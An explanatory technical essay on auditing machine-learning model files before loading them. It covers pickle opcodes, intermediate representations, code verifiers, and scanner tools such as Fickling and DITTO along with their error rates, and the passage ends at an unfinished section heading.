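# Auditing Model Files Through an Intermediate Representation Before Loading

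## Intermediate representations and what a model file contains

Most users get a trained neural network as a file. Someone trains the network and uploads the file to a public site such as Hugging Face, and other people download and load it instead of paying to train the network again. Loading, or deserialization, means rebuilding in memory the objects that the saving program wrote out. In some file formats, this includes executing instructions in the file, so loading a stranger's model can run the stranger's code before the network makes any predictions. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) point to malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face, some of which steal credentials or give an attacker a command line on the machine that loads them.

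An audit before loading aims to determine what a model file would do when loaded. Compilers also analyze programs without running them, by first translating each program into a small, explicit language called an intermediate representation. Several published tools do something similar with model files. How much they can determine depends on what the representation can express and what the original file contains.

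### Lowering one layer of a network

An intermediate representation, or IR, is a small language that sits between the source code people write and the machine code a processor runs. Programs are easier to analyse in an IR because the language is simple. Lowering translates a program into a simpler, more explicit language, while lifting translates a low-level or serialized form back into something easier to analyse. Compilers mostly lower programs, but someone auditing a model file usually has to lift it, because the file arrives without the source code that produced it.

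LLVM, the framework behind many C and C++ compilers, uses one intermediate representation (IR) in all phases of compilation, and a program in that IR can exist in memory, in a compact binary file or as readable text. MLIR applies the idea to machine learning, with a framework for translating a graph of operations and the data flowing between them into code for a particular kind of chip.

Here is one layer of a network in Python:

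```
y = relu(x @ W + b)
```

The `@` multiplies the input `x` by a table of weights, the `+` adds a bias, and `relu` replaces every negative number with zero. In a simplified IR the line becomes four instructions:

```
%1 = dot(%x, %W)
%2 = add(%1, %b)
%3 = constant(0.0)
%4 = maximum(%2, %3)
```

The first example program in OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification*, which defines an IR for machine learning models, flattens a 28-by-28 image into a row of 784 numbers, then uses weights to turn that row into ten outputs. The notation gives the shape of every value, so a checker can confirm without multiplying anything that a row of 784 numbers fits a 784-by-10 table of weights.

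The lowered version is longer and more repetitive than the Python, but easier for a program to analyze. It uses few kinds of instruction. Each name on the left receives a value exactly once, a convention called static single assignment, so a program can look up which instruction produced `%2`. Where two branches meet, the compiler adds an instruction that picks the value from whichever branch ran. Data moves only through these names, so if `%b` is not among an instruction's inputs, the bias does not enter the computation there.

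Now suppose the layer fetches its bias from disk:

```
y = relu(x @ W + read_bias("bias.bin"))
```

```
%1 = dot(%x, %W)
%2 = call read_bias("bias.bin")
%3 = add(%1, %2)
%4 = constant(0.0)
%5 = maximum(%3, %4)
```

In the IR, the read is a separate instruction with a name and an argument. The Python line also shows the read clearly, but Python doesn't require this. A class can attach code to the `+` sign or to the lookup of an attribute such as `layer.bias`, so a line can open the file without naming a function. A compiler that lowers such a line has to write the hidden method out as a call. If the compiler can't tell which method will run, the IR shows a call through a value that exists only at run time, and a reader can see that something is called but not what.

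Even when a call names its function plainly, the code for that function may be missing from the file. An old "hello world" example from LLVM contains the full definition of the main function but only a declaration of `puts`, the C library function that prints a line of text. The example includes the function's name, the argument and the argument's type, but the body is in a separate library. The call to `puts` is therefore an external call, and external calls appear in nearly every kind of model file that can do more than store numbers. A checker can prove that the program passes a certain string to `puts`, but the checker's author has to know from another source what `puts` does with it.

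### Exposing an act and excluding it

An IR can help an auditor by exposing a dangerous act or by excluding it. If the IR exposes the act, a program can still read a file, for example, but the read appears as a named call that someone can notice. They must then judge whether each call is safe, and they may judge wrongly. If the IR has no way to express the act, no program written in it can perform the act, so there are no individual calls to judge.

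StableHLO nearly excludes file access. OpenXLA describes its operations as a closed set, including arithmetic, reshaping and comparison, and ordinary tensor arithmetic cannot open a file. A translator therefore has no equivalent for `read_bias` in the arithmetic part of the language. It can stop with an error, which is evidence that the program does something tensor arithmetic does not do.

The translator could also lower the read to `custom_call`, a StableHLO operation that holds the name of an operation implemented elsewhere. The read then appears in the translated program, where StableHLO would otherwise have excluded it. The instruction has a flag for whether the operation has side effects, but whoever produced the program sets the flag, so an auditor can't rely on it. A policy of allowing only StableHLO without `custom_call` excludes far more than a policy of allowing any StableHLO,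 and it's worth checking whether any supposedly closed format has a similar way to call outside code.

A failed translation is weaker evidence of malice than it may seem, because translators also fail on harmless programs, often when nobody has written the rule for some rare feature. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that many models from scikit-learn, a library of traditional machine learning methods, can't be converted to ONNX, an exchange format that stores networks as graphs. That kind of failure is due to the converter's limited coverage and isn't evidence of malice. A failed translation therefore shows only that the program is outside the language the translator supports, and a person still has to find out why.

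The language's specification excludes certain instructions, but the program that reads the file can still have bugs. A malformed file may trigger them without containing any forbidden instruction.

### Checking code before it runs

Browsers, operating systems and language runtimes have accepted low-level code from untrusted sources for decades, and their checks show what proving properties of code before running it can and can't achieve.

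Java compilers produce class files in bytecode, a stack-based instruction language, and the Java Virtual Machine runs them. Oracle's *The class File Format* explains that the files are checked again at the receiving end because nothing guarantees that a proper compiler made them, and an adversary may have written them by hand. A more ordinary reason is that a class may have compiled correctly against a library that has since changed.

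The first check covers only the file's form. The file must begin with the right marker bytes, must not be truncated or have extra bytes at the end, and must contain well-formed names. This check doesn't establish that a method named in the file exists. Bytecode verification later checks the instructions. Whichever path execution takes, a file that passes will never take more values off the stack than it holds, read a variable before it is set, or give an instruction an argument of the wrong type. The machine can therefore skip those tests while the program runs.

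Nothing in that list concerns files or networks, so a well-typed Java program can delete a home directory. Java used to have a separate mechanism, the Security Manager, which checked sensitive operations against a policy while the program ran. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* records its removal from use in version 24 of Java's development kit. Verification remains, but it still guarantees only that the program follows the rules of the machine, not that the user would want to run it.

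WebAssembly, a low-level code format for browsers and other host programs, comes closer to addressing that second question. The version 2.0 specification (W3C, 2025) divides the handling of a module into decoding, validation and execution. Validation is a type check. Each instruction in a function must find values of the right types on the stack after the previous instructions have run. For example, the instruction that adds two 32-bit integers takes two such integers from the stack and puts one back. A host may instantiate only valid modules.

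So far this resembles Java, but WebAssembly differs in how a program reaches the outside world. WebAssembly code has no built-in access to files, the network or the operating system. It can reach them only through functions that the host supplies, and the module must list each of these as an import, with a name and a type. According to the *Security* page of WASI, the standard interface for running WebAssembly outside browsers, a module starts with no outside access by default and receives only what the host grants. An auditor who wants to know whether a module could read a file can therefore begin with the imports, which are much quicker to read than the code.

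A WebAssembly module may define a start function that runs automatically when the host instantiates the module. Some model formats are dangerous because loading them can also run code, but the start function is tolerable because it can access only what the host chooses to provide.

The third system is eBPF, which lets users load small programs into a running operating system's kernel, where a bad memory access can crash the whole machine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how every program must first pass through a verifier. According to the *eBPF verifier* page of the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier works in two steps. It first checks the program's structure and rejects unreachable instructions and loops, although since version 5.3, released in 2019, Linux has accepted loops that the verifier can show will end. It then follows the paths through the program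 and simulates each instruction, recording the type and possible values of each register's contents.

Suppose a program reads one byte from memory. The verifier cannot determine the byte's value, but it can record that the value lies between 0 and 255. If the program then multiplies it by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3,570. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the number is at least 9 on the "yes" branch and at most 8 on the "no" branch. With these ranges, the verifier can show that an access stays inside its buffer for every possible input without trying each one. To save work, it also drops a path when it reaches an instruction in a state already covered by an earlier one that it accepted.

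The eBPF verifier also controls calls. Each kind of eBPF program has its own list of kernel functions that it may call, and the verifier checks that the arguments are valid. As with `puts`, the analysis doesn't cover what the called functions do, but here somebody has vetted the list. According to the Linux kernel documentation, whoever makes a function available to eBPF programs has to think through its safety beforehand.

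All three systems have to give something up, because no checker can always correctly determine whether a program will ever read a file. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P inside an interpreter with no file access and then reads a file. The second program reads a file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every P. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalizes this result. For programs in an unrestricted language, no procedure can decide any question about behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Rice stated the theorem for the function that a program computes, but the example shows that the reasoning also applies to acts such as reading a file.

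Checkers can deal with this limit in two ways, and real ones use both. They can restrict the language, as WebAssembly does with outside access and eBPF did with loops. Or they can approximate, by answering an easier question on which a "yes" still implies safety. Approximation causes some good programs to fail. If an eBPF program adds a number wider than 16 bits to a pointer into a network packet, the verifier stops tracking how far that pointer may safely reach, and it rejects later reads through the pointer even where the author wrote a proper bounds check. That seems a fair tradeoff for a kernel. With model files, the theorem matters mostly for the external calls, because the instructions in the file may be simple enough to analyse completely, while the functions they name are ordinary, unrestricted Python.

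### What a model file holds

The simplest model files contain only weights, stored as arrays of numbers with names and shapes. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, is one such format. Whoever loads the file must already have the code that defines the network. Other formats, such as ONNX, add a declarative description of the network, typically a computational graph that lists operators and the tensors that flow between them.

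Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, instead stores a list of opcodes. A small stack-based interpreter inside Python, called the pickle machine, executes them in order and leaves the finished object on top of the stack. Some opcodes create plain numbers and lists, while others import a Python function or class (a callable) by name and call it. Pickle is popular because this generality lets a researcher save almost any Python object with one line of code, without describing its structure. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for developing models, saves its checkpoints with pickle. The checkpoint is often an archive with the pickle inside, so an inspection tool must first find the part that PyTorch would open.

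Digregorio and colleagues classify formats in two ways. A code-based format, such as pickle, serializes code objects directly, while a data-based format describes the model declaratively, for example in JSON. A self-contained file has everything needed to restore the model with one loading call, and other files need the model's definition from elsewhere. The two distinctions are independent. For example, PyTorch's weights-only loading setting reads a code-based format, but the user has to supply the model.

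A data-based format can still be unsafe. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *DITTO* that data-based formats give stronger guarantees because a fixed schema limits their content. This is true of safetensors but not of SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow framework, which Digregorio and colleagues class as data-based while noting that it permits arbitrary code execution by design. SavedModel stores a graph as data, but the framework executes the graph's operators, which can do more than arithmetic. Similarly, a JSON file can contain the name of a Python class that the loader then imports.

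Kellas and colleagues judge a format's security by how expressive its operations are, which seems the better test. Safetensors excludes nearly everything. ONNX and SavedModel allow some operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though they know of no real attacks that did so. Pickle permits almost anything, so lifting a pickle file to an intermediate representation can at best expose what the file would do.

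Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, the last of their ten measurements, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle model. About 21% had only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories containing pickle models accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many of these also offer a safetensors copy and keep the pickle file for older software, so people must load pickle files less often than the download count suggests.

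Qin and colleagues found a much smaller share, 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%). They also required more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier count included popular repositories of any age. Kellas and colleagues classified files by extension. Qin and colleagues started with extensions, then used Hugging Face's scan results where those existed and tested the remaining files, which removed 580 that did not need pickle. Because of these differences, the two percentages don't show that pickle use fell from 45% to 9% in a year. New projects may well be moving away from pickle, but these figures can't establish that, and the old files can still be downloaded. Some newer repositories also use pickle, and the most popular of those in the sample, a model from OpenAI, has 7.2 million downloads a month.

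### Scanners, restricted loaders and their error rates

Someone who needs to use a pickle model has two main kinds of tool available, scanners and restricted loaders. A scanner inspects the file before loading and reports what looks dangerous. A restricted loader refuses any operation outside its policy while it rebuilds the model. Either tool can use an allowlist, which permits only the items on it, or a denylist, which permits everything except the items on it. Kellas and colleagues describe scanners as denylist tools and loaders as allowlist tools, which is roughly right, but Qin and colleagues find more variety among scanners. One uses an allowlist, another uses a denylist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines them.

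A denylist misses dangerous functions that nobody thought to list, while an allowlist blocks harmless models that use an unlisted function. If a restricted loader blocks a model, the user has to extend the list or turn off the protection to load it. A scanner's warning is less disruptive because the user can ignore it.

A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags as malicious, and its false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it passes as harmless. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 harmless models, it flagged 177, a false-positive rate of 25.1%. They compute both rates only over files that the scanner managed to process, and report the share it processed separately, as scanning coverage. Readers need the coverage figure to interpret the error rates, because a scanner that crashes on every difficult file could still have very low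 error rates on the easy ones.

Even a low false-positive rate can mean many false alarms, because malicious models are rare. If ten of 10,000 files are malicious, a scanner that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result in Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face labeled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 with the milder "caution". About a third of the files therefore carried a warning, and probably few users look into them.

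False-negative rates need a different kind of caution because they rest on small collections of malicious files. Kellas and colleagues tested with 84 malicious models, some of them synthetic, and Qin and colleagues with 92. If a tool misses none of 92 files drawn at random, the true miss rate could still be around 3%. Attackers can also download the same scanners and test files against them before uploading, so malicious files are not a random sample.

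## Fickling: turning a pickle file back into Python code

In 2021 the security company Trail of Bits released Fickling, an open-source tool that translates a pickle file into ordinary Python code without loading it. An auditor can read the code to see what loading the file would do, and Fickling can also search the code for signs of malice. The translation is fairly easy because pickle's instruction language is much simpler than Python.

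### The pickle machine

According to Python's documentation of the opcodes, the pickle machine has no instructions for looping, branching or arithmetic, so it executes each opcode exactly once, ending with STOP. Most opcodes either push an object onto the stack or take objects off it. The machine also has a numbered store called the memo, for objects that are used again later in the file, such as a list that appears in two places.

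Most opcodes only build plain data. When a recent version of Python saves the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it writes eleven opcodes:

| Opcode | Stack afterwards, with the top on the right |
|---|---|
| PROTO | empty |
| FRAME | empty |
| EMPTY_LIST | `[]` |
| MEMOIZE | `[]` |
| MARK | `[]`, mark |
| BININT1 1 | `[]`, mark, `1` |
| BININT1 2 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `2` |
| BININT1 3 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `2`, `3` |
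| BININT1 4 | `[]`, mark, `1`, `2`, `3`, `4` |
| APPENDS | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
| STOP | empty, and the list is the result |

PROTO gives the version of the pickle format, and FRAME gives the amount of data the loader can read ahead. MEMOIZE stores the list in the memo, although nothing in this file fetches it again. BININT1 pushes a whole number between 0 and 255. The mark is needed because APPENDS has no count of how many items to add. APPENDS takes everything above the mark, adds it to the list underneath and discards the mark.

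If pickle had only opcodes like these, a file could hold numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and loading it would not run anyone else's code. The security problem comes from a few other opcodes:

| Act | Main opcodes | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Import a callable | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL | Looks up a function or class by its module and name, and pushes it |
| Call it | REDUCE, NEWOBJ | Replaces a callable and its arguments with the result of the call |
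| Alter an object | BUILD | Takes a saved state off the stack and applies it to the object below |

An import can run code, because Python executes a module's top-level statements when it first imports the module. For this reason Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment*, the post that introduced Fickling, treats GLOBAL as dangerous even in a file that never uses REDUCE. BUILD can also run code, because if the object has a `__setstate__` method, the machine calls it with the saved state. Otherwise the machine copies the saved entries into the object's attributes.

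Python's developers write in the opcode documentation that the pickle machine has "no function calls". This is true in the sense that a pickle file can't define a function and then jump to it. But the REDUCE opcode passes control to Python, which has the loops and branches that the pickle machine lacks. The simple opcodes therefore make a pickle file easier to analyse, but they don't limit what loading it can do.

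Python's developers also keep every old opcode so that old files remain readable. Some of these duplicate newer ones. INST and OBJ, for example, also build class instances. A tool that reads pickle files has to support every opcode, even those that current versions of Python no longer write.

### Why harmless models make calls

A loader can't refuse all files that contain REDUCE, because ordinary Python objects depend on it. Pickle has dedicated opcodes for common types such as numbers and lists. For other objects, it calls a method named `__reduce__` when saving, and the method returns instructions for rebuilding the object.

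According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the recipe is usually a tuple of two to six items. The first is a callable that creates the initial version of the object, and the second is a tuple of arguments for it. The optional remaining items are a state to apply to the object, items to append to it, key-value pairs to store in it, and a function that applies the state in place of `__setstate__`. Python translates the recipe into opcodes, with an import and a REDUCE for the callable and its arguments, and usually a BUILD for the state.

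Most programmers never write a `__reduce__` method. By default, Python saves the name of the object's class and the object's attributes. When loading the object, it creates an empty instance, usually without running the class's setup method, `__init__`, and restores the saved attributes.

PyTorch checkpoints use the same mechanism. PyTorch usually keeps a network's weights in an `OrderedDict`, a dictionary type from Python's standard library. Loading the checkpoint rebuilds this dictionary by importing the class, calling it and filling in the entries, and rebuilds each tensor by calling one of PyTorch's own functions. So even a checkpoint that contains only weights has imports and many calls. A malicious file would use the same opcodes, so an auditor has to check which functions the file calls and with what arguments to tell the two apart.

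### Lifting the opcodes

Python's standard *pickletools* module prints a pickle file's opcodes in order, with their positions and arguments, without executing them. It also checks some aspects of the file's form, for example that no opcode takes more items off the stack than the stack holds. These checks resemble a small part of what Java's bytecode verifier does.

A disassembly is hard to read because the reader has to keep track of the stack. Suppose a checkpoint records that training took two days, as a `timedelta`, Python's standard object for a length of time. The disassembly has separate lines for the module's name, the class's name, the import, each of three numbers, the grouping of those numbers into a tuple, and the REDUCE instruction. A reader can work out from these lines which arguments belong to which callable, but doing this for a model with hundreds of tensors would be tedious.

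Fickling keeps track of the stack automatically. It has its own version of the pickle machine, which executes the opcodes symbolically: where Python's machine would put an object on the stack, Fickling puts a piece of Python code that describes the object. In the `timedelta` example, Python's machine imports the class when it reaches the import opcode. Fickling writes an import statement and pushes the name `timedelta`. The three numbers become the expression `(2, 0, 0)`, which stands for days, seconds and microseconds. At REDUCE, Fickling makes no call. It writes the call down, assigns the result to a new variable and pushes the variable's name. The finished program looks like this:

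```
from datetime import timedelta
_var0 = timedelta(2, 0, 0)
result = _var0
```

Fickling stores the program as an abstract syntax tree, a data structure in which each part of a Python statement has its own labelled node. For the list of four numbers, Trail of Bits' *Fickling* documentation gives a tree that comes to the following, without some bookkeeping fields:

```
Module
  Assign
    target: Name "result"
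    value: List
      Constant 1
      Constant 2
      Constant 3
      Constant 4
```

Written as text, the tree is the single line `result = [1, 2, 3, 4]`, an assignment that replaces eleven stack operations. The mark and the memo are gone because they were only used to build the list. The tree is more useful than the text for automatic checks because a program can find every node that represents a call without parsing anything.

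This tree serves as an intermediate representation. Like many compilers' IRs, it conveniently makes imports and calls explicit and gives each call's result its own variable. A pickle file is also unusually easy to analyse because it has exactly one path, so Fickling covers all of it in a single pass. The eBPF verifier, by contrast, has to consider the many paths that a program with branches might take. Because Fickling records calls without executing them, Trail of Bits considers it safe to run on malicious files.

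The tree is Python code, though, so inspecting it can reveal a dangerous act but can't rule one out. Checks on the tree also depend on Fickling translating the opcodes faithfully. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that Fickling used to drop some imports during this translation, which hid them from later checks. Trail of Bits fixed this in version 0.1.7.

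### Checks on the decompiled program

An auditor can read the decompiled program directly, which may be enough for a small file. JFrog, a company that scans models and other software packages, recommends this approach in *Pickle-based model with embedded malicious code*. The auditor extracts the pickle data from the model file, decompiles it with Fickling and looks through the syntax tree for malicious instructions.

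JFrog also gives a reason to suspect anything in the tree that isn't needed to rebuild the model. Developers sometimes ship setup code with a model, for example to set environment variables or download extra software, but they very rarely put it in the pickle data. They leave it for the user to run by hand, or use another feature of the loading library. Setup code that runs automatically from inside a pickle is therefore probably malicious, even when it resembles something a developer might legitimately want to do.

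Fickling has automatic checks for larger numbers of files. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* describes how the company split these checks into separate analyses, each looking for one kind of suspicious behaviour, such as unsafe imports or unused variables. Fickling then reports an overall severity, an explanation and the piece of code that triggered each finding. In a sample report in the tool's documentation, the file calls `eval`, Python's built-in function for running text as code, but never uses the result. Fickling reports both facts and labels the file overtly malicious.

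An unused result is suspicious because of how Python writes pickle files. Python walks through the object that the user wants to save and writes a call only where some part of that object needs one. When the file is loaded, the result of each call should therefore end up somewhere in the finished object. Now consider this program:

```
from datetime import timedelta
_var0 = timedelta(2, 0, 0)
result = [1, 2, 3, 4]
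```

The call creates a length of time and discards it. This is harmless, but it's hard to see why saving a list would have produced the call, so someone probably edited the file or wrote it by hand. If the discarded call were to an unfamiliar function, the most likely explanation would be that somebody wanted its side effects. A compiler would delete a call whose result is unused if it could establish that the call had no side effects. Fickling has no information about side effects, and deleting a pointless call would in any case hide what an auditor wants to find.

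Trail of Bits treats an unsafe import as much stronger evidence than an unused variable, which seems right. An unused variable shows that the file is odd but not that it is dangerous, and the check can't flag a call whose result the model uses. The company still argues for reporting such details, partly because they help an analyst understand what the unsafe import is for.

Developers can set Fickling to run these checks whenever a program loads a pickle file and to raise an error if it flags the file. Passing the checks is only weak evidence that a file is safe. In the launch post's example, Fickling finds no overtly unsafe code in a harmless list, but still warns that the file may be unsafe and shouldn't be loaded if it comes from an untrusted source. The function that gives a yes-or-no answer is named `is_likely_safe`, which reflects this uncertainty.

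### An allowlist of imports

*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a different kind of protection that Trail of Bits added in September 2025, an allowlist of imports that machine learning models commonly need. The company argued that other scanners rely on denylists, although not all of them do, and that no denylist can cover every Python library.

The feature works as a restricted loader, but Trail of Bits calls it a scanner. When a developer adds one line at the start of a program, Fickling replaces Python's usual unpickling code with its own. As a file loads, Fickling compares each import with the allowlist and stops with an error at the first one that isn't on the list. Although Fickling is best known for decompiling pickle files, this protection checks only the names of the imports. It ignores the arguments of calls and whether the program uses their results.

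Python's developers have long documented a way to do this. A programmer can override `find_class`, the method the pickle machine uses to look up functions and classes, so that it rejects any name outside a chosen set. Up to version 2.2, Python even had a crude built-in allowlist. REDUCE could call an ordinary function only if someone had registered it or marked it as safe for unpickling. The developers removed these checks in version 2.3. They explain in the opcode documentation that nobody had done the security analysis needed to guarantee that loading untrusted pickles was safe, and that no use for it justified the effort. Public sharing of models has since become such a use, and Trail of Bits has in effect done part of the analysis for a limited set of imports.

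To decide what belongs on the list, the company reviewed published attacks on pickle and drew up four conditions for a safe import:

- It can't execute code or lead to code being executed, whatever form the code takes.
- It can't read or change the attributes or items of objects.
- It can't import other Python objects or obtain references to objects that Python has already loaded.
- It can't start another deserialization, even indirectly.

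The last two conditions protect the list itself, because an approved function that could fetch other functions would make the list pointless. Trail of Bits concluded that a file whose imports all meet the four conditions can't carry an exploit. This strong claim has to be established separately for every entry. For a class, somebody has to check both what happens when a program creates an instance and what the class's `__setstate__` method does, because BUILD may run that method too.

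The claim is also more optimistic than the company's earlier statements. In its 2021 launch post, Trail of Bits said that attackers could almost always get around a custom unpickler and that there was no guaranteed way to load an untrusted pickle file safely. In the later post on Fickling's analyses, it again described restricted unpicklers as less than foolproof. The positions may be compatible if the earlier statements were about loaders with looser rules, but the company doesn't discuss the change. It still recommends avoiding pickle altogether and using safetensors.

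An allowlist is practical only if harmless models use a limited number of imports. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, found that most used the same few imports, and put the harmless ones on the allowlist. It then tested Fickling on clean files from public Hugging Face repositories and on copies of those files with malicious code inserted. Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

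These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. Trail of Bits doesn't give the number of files in either set, or say whether the clean files were separate from the 3,000 it used to build the list. If they overlapped, the 1% would understate how often Fickling blocks new harmless models. The 100% is close to what the design guarantees. Inserted code normally needs a dangerous import, so Fickling would normally miss it only if the reviewers had approved that import by mistake. The scanner's security therefore depends mainly on the manual review of the list. Qin and colleagues ran a more independent test, measuring error rates on another collection, PickleBench.

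Users can also weaken the list of allowed imports. If Fickling blocks a model they need, they can add the missing import with a single argument. Trail of Bits warns them to make sure the import is safe and offers to review it. But many users will not be able to judge this themselves, and a user with a deadline may not wait for a review.

### Four tools as a gate

An organization that uses many outside models may want to check each one once and store the approved ones in an internal registry, from which staff can load them freely. In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the security training organization SANS, Nice (2026) asked whether static analysis, which means inspecting the file without loading the model, is reliable enough for this kind of screening.

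Nice built a controlled collection of clean and poisoned model files, serialized in three common ways, and used several families of high-risk opcodes to insert the malicious logic. Nice then ran four tools on the files: `pickletools`, which disassembles the opcodes; Fickling, which decompiles and analyses them; and ModelScan and PickleScan, two scanners made for model files. The tools could detect inserted logic before loading, but their results differed. Some flagged too many harmless models, while others missed poisoned files in certain formats. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail policy based on a single tool is brittle, especially since attackers keep developing new ways to avoid detection.

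Both kinds of error are easy to explain. `pickletools` shows opcodes but doesn't classify files as safe or unsafe, so anyone who uses it to screen files has to supply a rule, and a simple rule such as "reject any file with REDUCE" would reject almost every ordinary checkpoint. The location of the pickle data also varies by format. Trail of Bits lists eight formats that people call PyTorch files, and PyTorch's standard loading function reads four of them. A tool that doesn't recognise one of these may never examine the instructions that PyTorch would execute.

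An organization could respond to Nice's conclusion by using several tools and admitting only the files that all of them pass. This would catch more malicious files but also raise more false alarms. If two tools each flag 5% of harmless models, and rarely the same ones, together they will block nearly 10% of harmless models. Someone would have to review the blocked models by hand, and Fickling's decompiled code is probably the most convenient thing for them to read. Fickling may be more valuable to an organization for this review than as another automatic check.

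### Calls to code outside the file

The decompiled program names each callable that the file imports and shows the arguments it receives. If the file calls something that an earlier call returned, the program has only a variable in place of the name, because the value won't exist until the earlier call has run. The program doesn't include the code of the functions it calls because, according to Python's documentation, pickle saves functions and classes by name only. The developers chose this for classes so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the older version.

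The same documentation has a harmless example that shows how much this can leave out. A class named `TextReader` reads a text file line by line. Python can't pickle an open file, so when it saves a reader, it stores only the file's name and the number of lines read so far. Lifted into Python, the loading of such an object would look roughly like this:

```
from reader import TextReader
_var0 = TextReader.__new__(TextReader)
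_var0.__setstate__({"filename": "notes.txt", "lineno": 2})
result = _var0
```

The program creates an empty `TextReader` and restores its saved state. None of its four lines opens a file, but the `__setstate__` method of `TextReader` opens `notes.txt` and reads two lines to return to the reader's earlier position. The filename might make an auditor suspect this, but confirming it requires the source code of `TextReader`, which is on the machine that loads the model. Another machine may have a different version of the class, so the same pickle file could behave differently there even though it decompiles to the same program. This makes the effects of an external call hard to predict from the file alone.

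## DITTO: tracing what a pickle file would do without doing it

Some Python functions, such as `getattr`, which fetches an object's attribute by name, appear in both harmless and malicious pickle files. Many models in Ultralytics' popular YOLO image-recognition family need `getattr` to load, but scanners such as ModelScan and PickleScan flag it wherever they find it. To tell the two uses apart, an auditor has to check which attribute the file fetches and what it does with the result.

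Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner of about 700 lines of Python, to collect this information without running the file. DITTO traces what the file would do during loading and removes the steps irrelevant to security. A language model is then used to classify the file as malicious or not, based on the remaining trace.

### Letting the framework find the pickle data

A scanner may look for the pickle data in an archive differently from the framework that later loads the file. Because of this mismatch, called a parser differential, the scanner may analyse the wrong data or none at all.

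DITTO avoids this problem by calling the framework's own loading function. The framework opens the archive, decompresses it if necessary and locates the pickle data, as it would for an ordinary user. When the framework calls Python's pickle machine to process the data, DITTO intercepts the call and takes the data. Its developers therefore don't have to write and maintain a copy of each framework's file-reading code.

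DITTO supports six loading functions, including those of PyTorch, NumPy and Python's own `pickle` module. It normally chooses one by the file's extension, but extensions can mislead, so the user can also specify the function. Qin and colleagues guarantee that DITTO sees every pickle stream in a file only if the loading function is the right one. Asking the user to name it seems reasonable, since they are about to load the model anyway.

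This approach runs the framework's file-parsing code on untrusted bytes, so a malformed file could exploit a bug in the archive or decompression code before DITTO takes over. The paper's threat model assumes that the framework is trusted and has not been tampered with, but it could still have bugs. It would be sensible to produce the trace inside a container that holds nothing valuable and send only the finished trace to the language model.

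### Recording an operation in place of executing it

Once DITTO has the pickle data, it runs the opcodes in its own emulator of the pickle machine. The emulator carries out routine opcodes, such as those that build numbers and lists, just as Python would. When it reaches a sensitive import, call or change to an object, it creates a symbolic value instead of performing the operation. This placeholder contains an identifying number, the operation's name and its operands.

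Later opcodes can use the placeholder like any other object. If the file imports a function and then calls it, the placeholder for the call's result contains the number of the placeholder for the import. These links make the trace a graph, so a program can follow any value back to the operations that produced it. Fickling also executes pickle files symbolically, but its verdicts depend mostly on which names a file imports, while DITTO's also depend on the links between placeholders.

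Alterations need the same treatment as calls because a pickle file can modify objects that belong to Python or a library rather than to the model. Sometimes the target of an import depends on earlier loading steps. DITTO marks such an import as unresolved and keeps it for analysis instead of guessing the target.

To decide what needs analysis, DITTO uses the allowlist of PyTorch's restricted loader, which includes tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few standard Python classes. DITTO reads the list from the installed version of PyTorch, so traces may differ slightly between machines. Being absent from the list doesn't make a name malicious, and DITTO only examines it further. A dangerous name on the list would be a more serious mistake than a harmless name left off it, because DITTO treats operations that involve only listed names as routine and may never pass them to the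 language model. Qin and colleagues know of no attack built entirely from names on PyTorch's list.

### Cutting the trace down

A complete trace is too long to be useful. In the authors' test collection the average trace had 2,995 states, where a state is one recorded step of the loading, and most of these concerned the routine rebuilding of weights. Suppose that a small checkpoint produces the following six states, leaving out the steps that assemble the pieces into a finished model:

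```
1  import  collections.OrderedDict
2  call    1  with ()
3  import  datetime.timedelta
4  call    3  with (2, 0, 0)
5  import  torch.Size
6  call    5  with ([784, 10])
```

The allowlist includes `OrderedDict` and `Size` but not `timedelta`, so state 4 is the only sensitive call. The extraction algorithm starts with a worklist of all sensitive states, here just state 4, and takes states off it one at a time until it is empty. If the algorithm hasn't already kept a state, it keeps it and adds every state that its operands refer to to the worklist. State 4 refers to state 3, which refers to nothing earlier, so the algorithm outputs states 3 and 4 in their original order.

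The algorithm expands each state at most once, so it always finishes, even when many states refer to the same import. Compilers remove dead code similarly. They start from the instructions with visible effects, mark everything those instructions depend on, and delete the rest.

The walk only goes backward, from a call to the values it uses. DITTO still captures what the file does with the result afterwards, because it also treats a later call or alteration that uses a symbolic value as sensitive and starts another backward walk from there.

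Qin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a malicious model from Hugging Face. Its complete trace has 258 states and takes up 42 KB. DITTO keeps two of these states, the import of `eval` and the call to it, which together take up 8 KB. The language model's report identifies that the file passes code to `eval` and classifies the file as likely malicious.

That example is unusually simple. Across the test collection, DITTO kept an average of 404 states and a maximum of 5,103, so a person would still have a lot to read for many models.

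### What the language model has to judge

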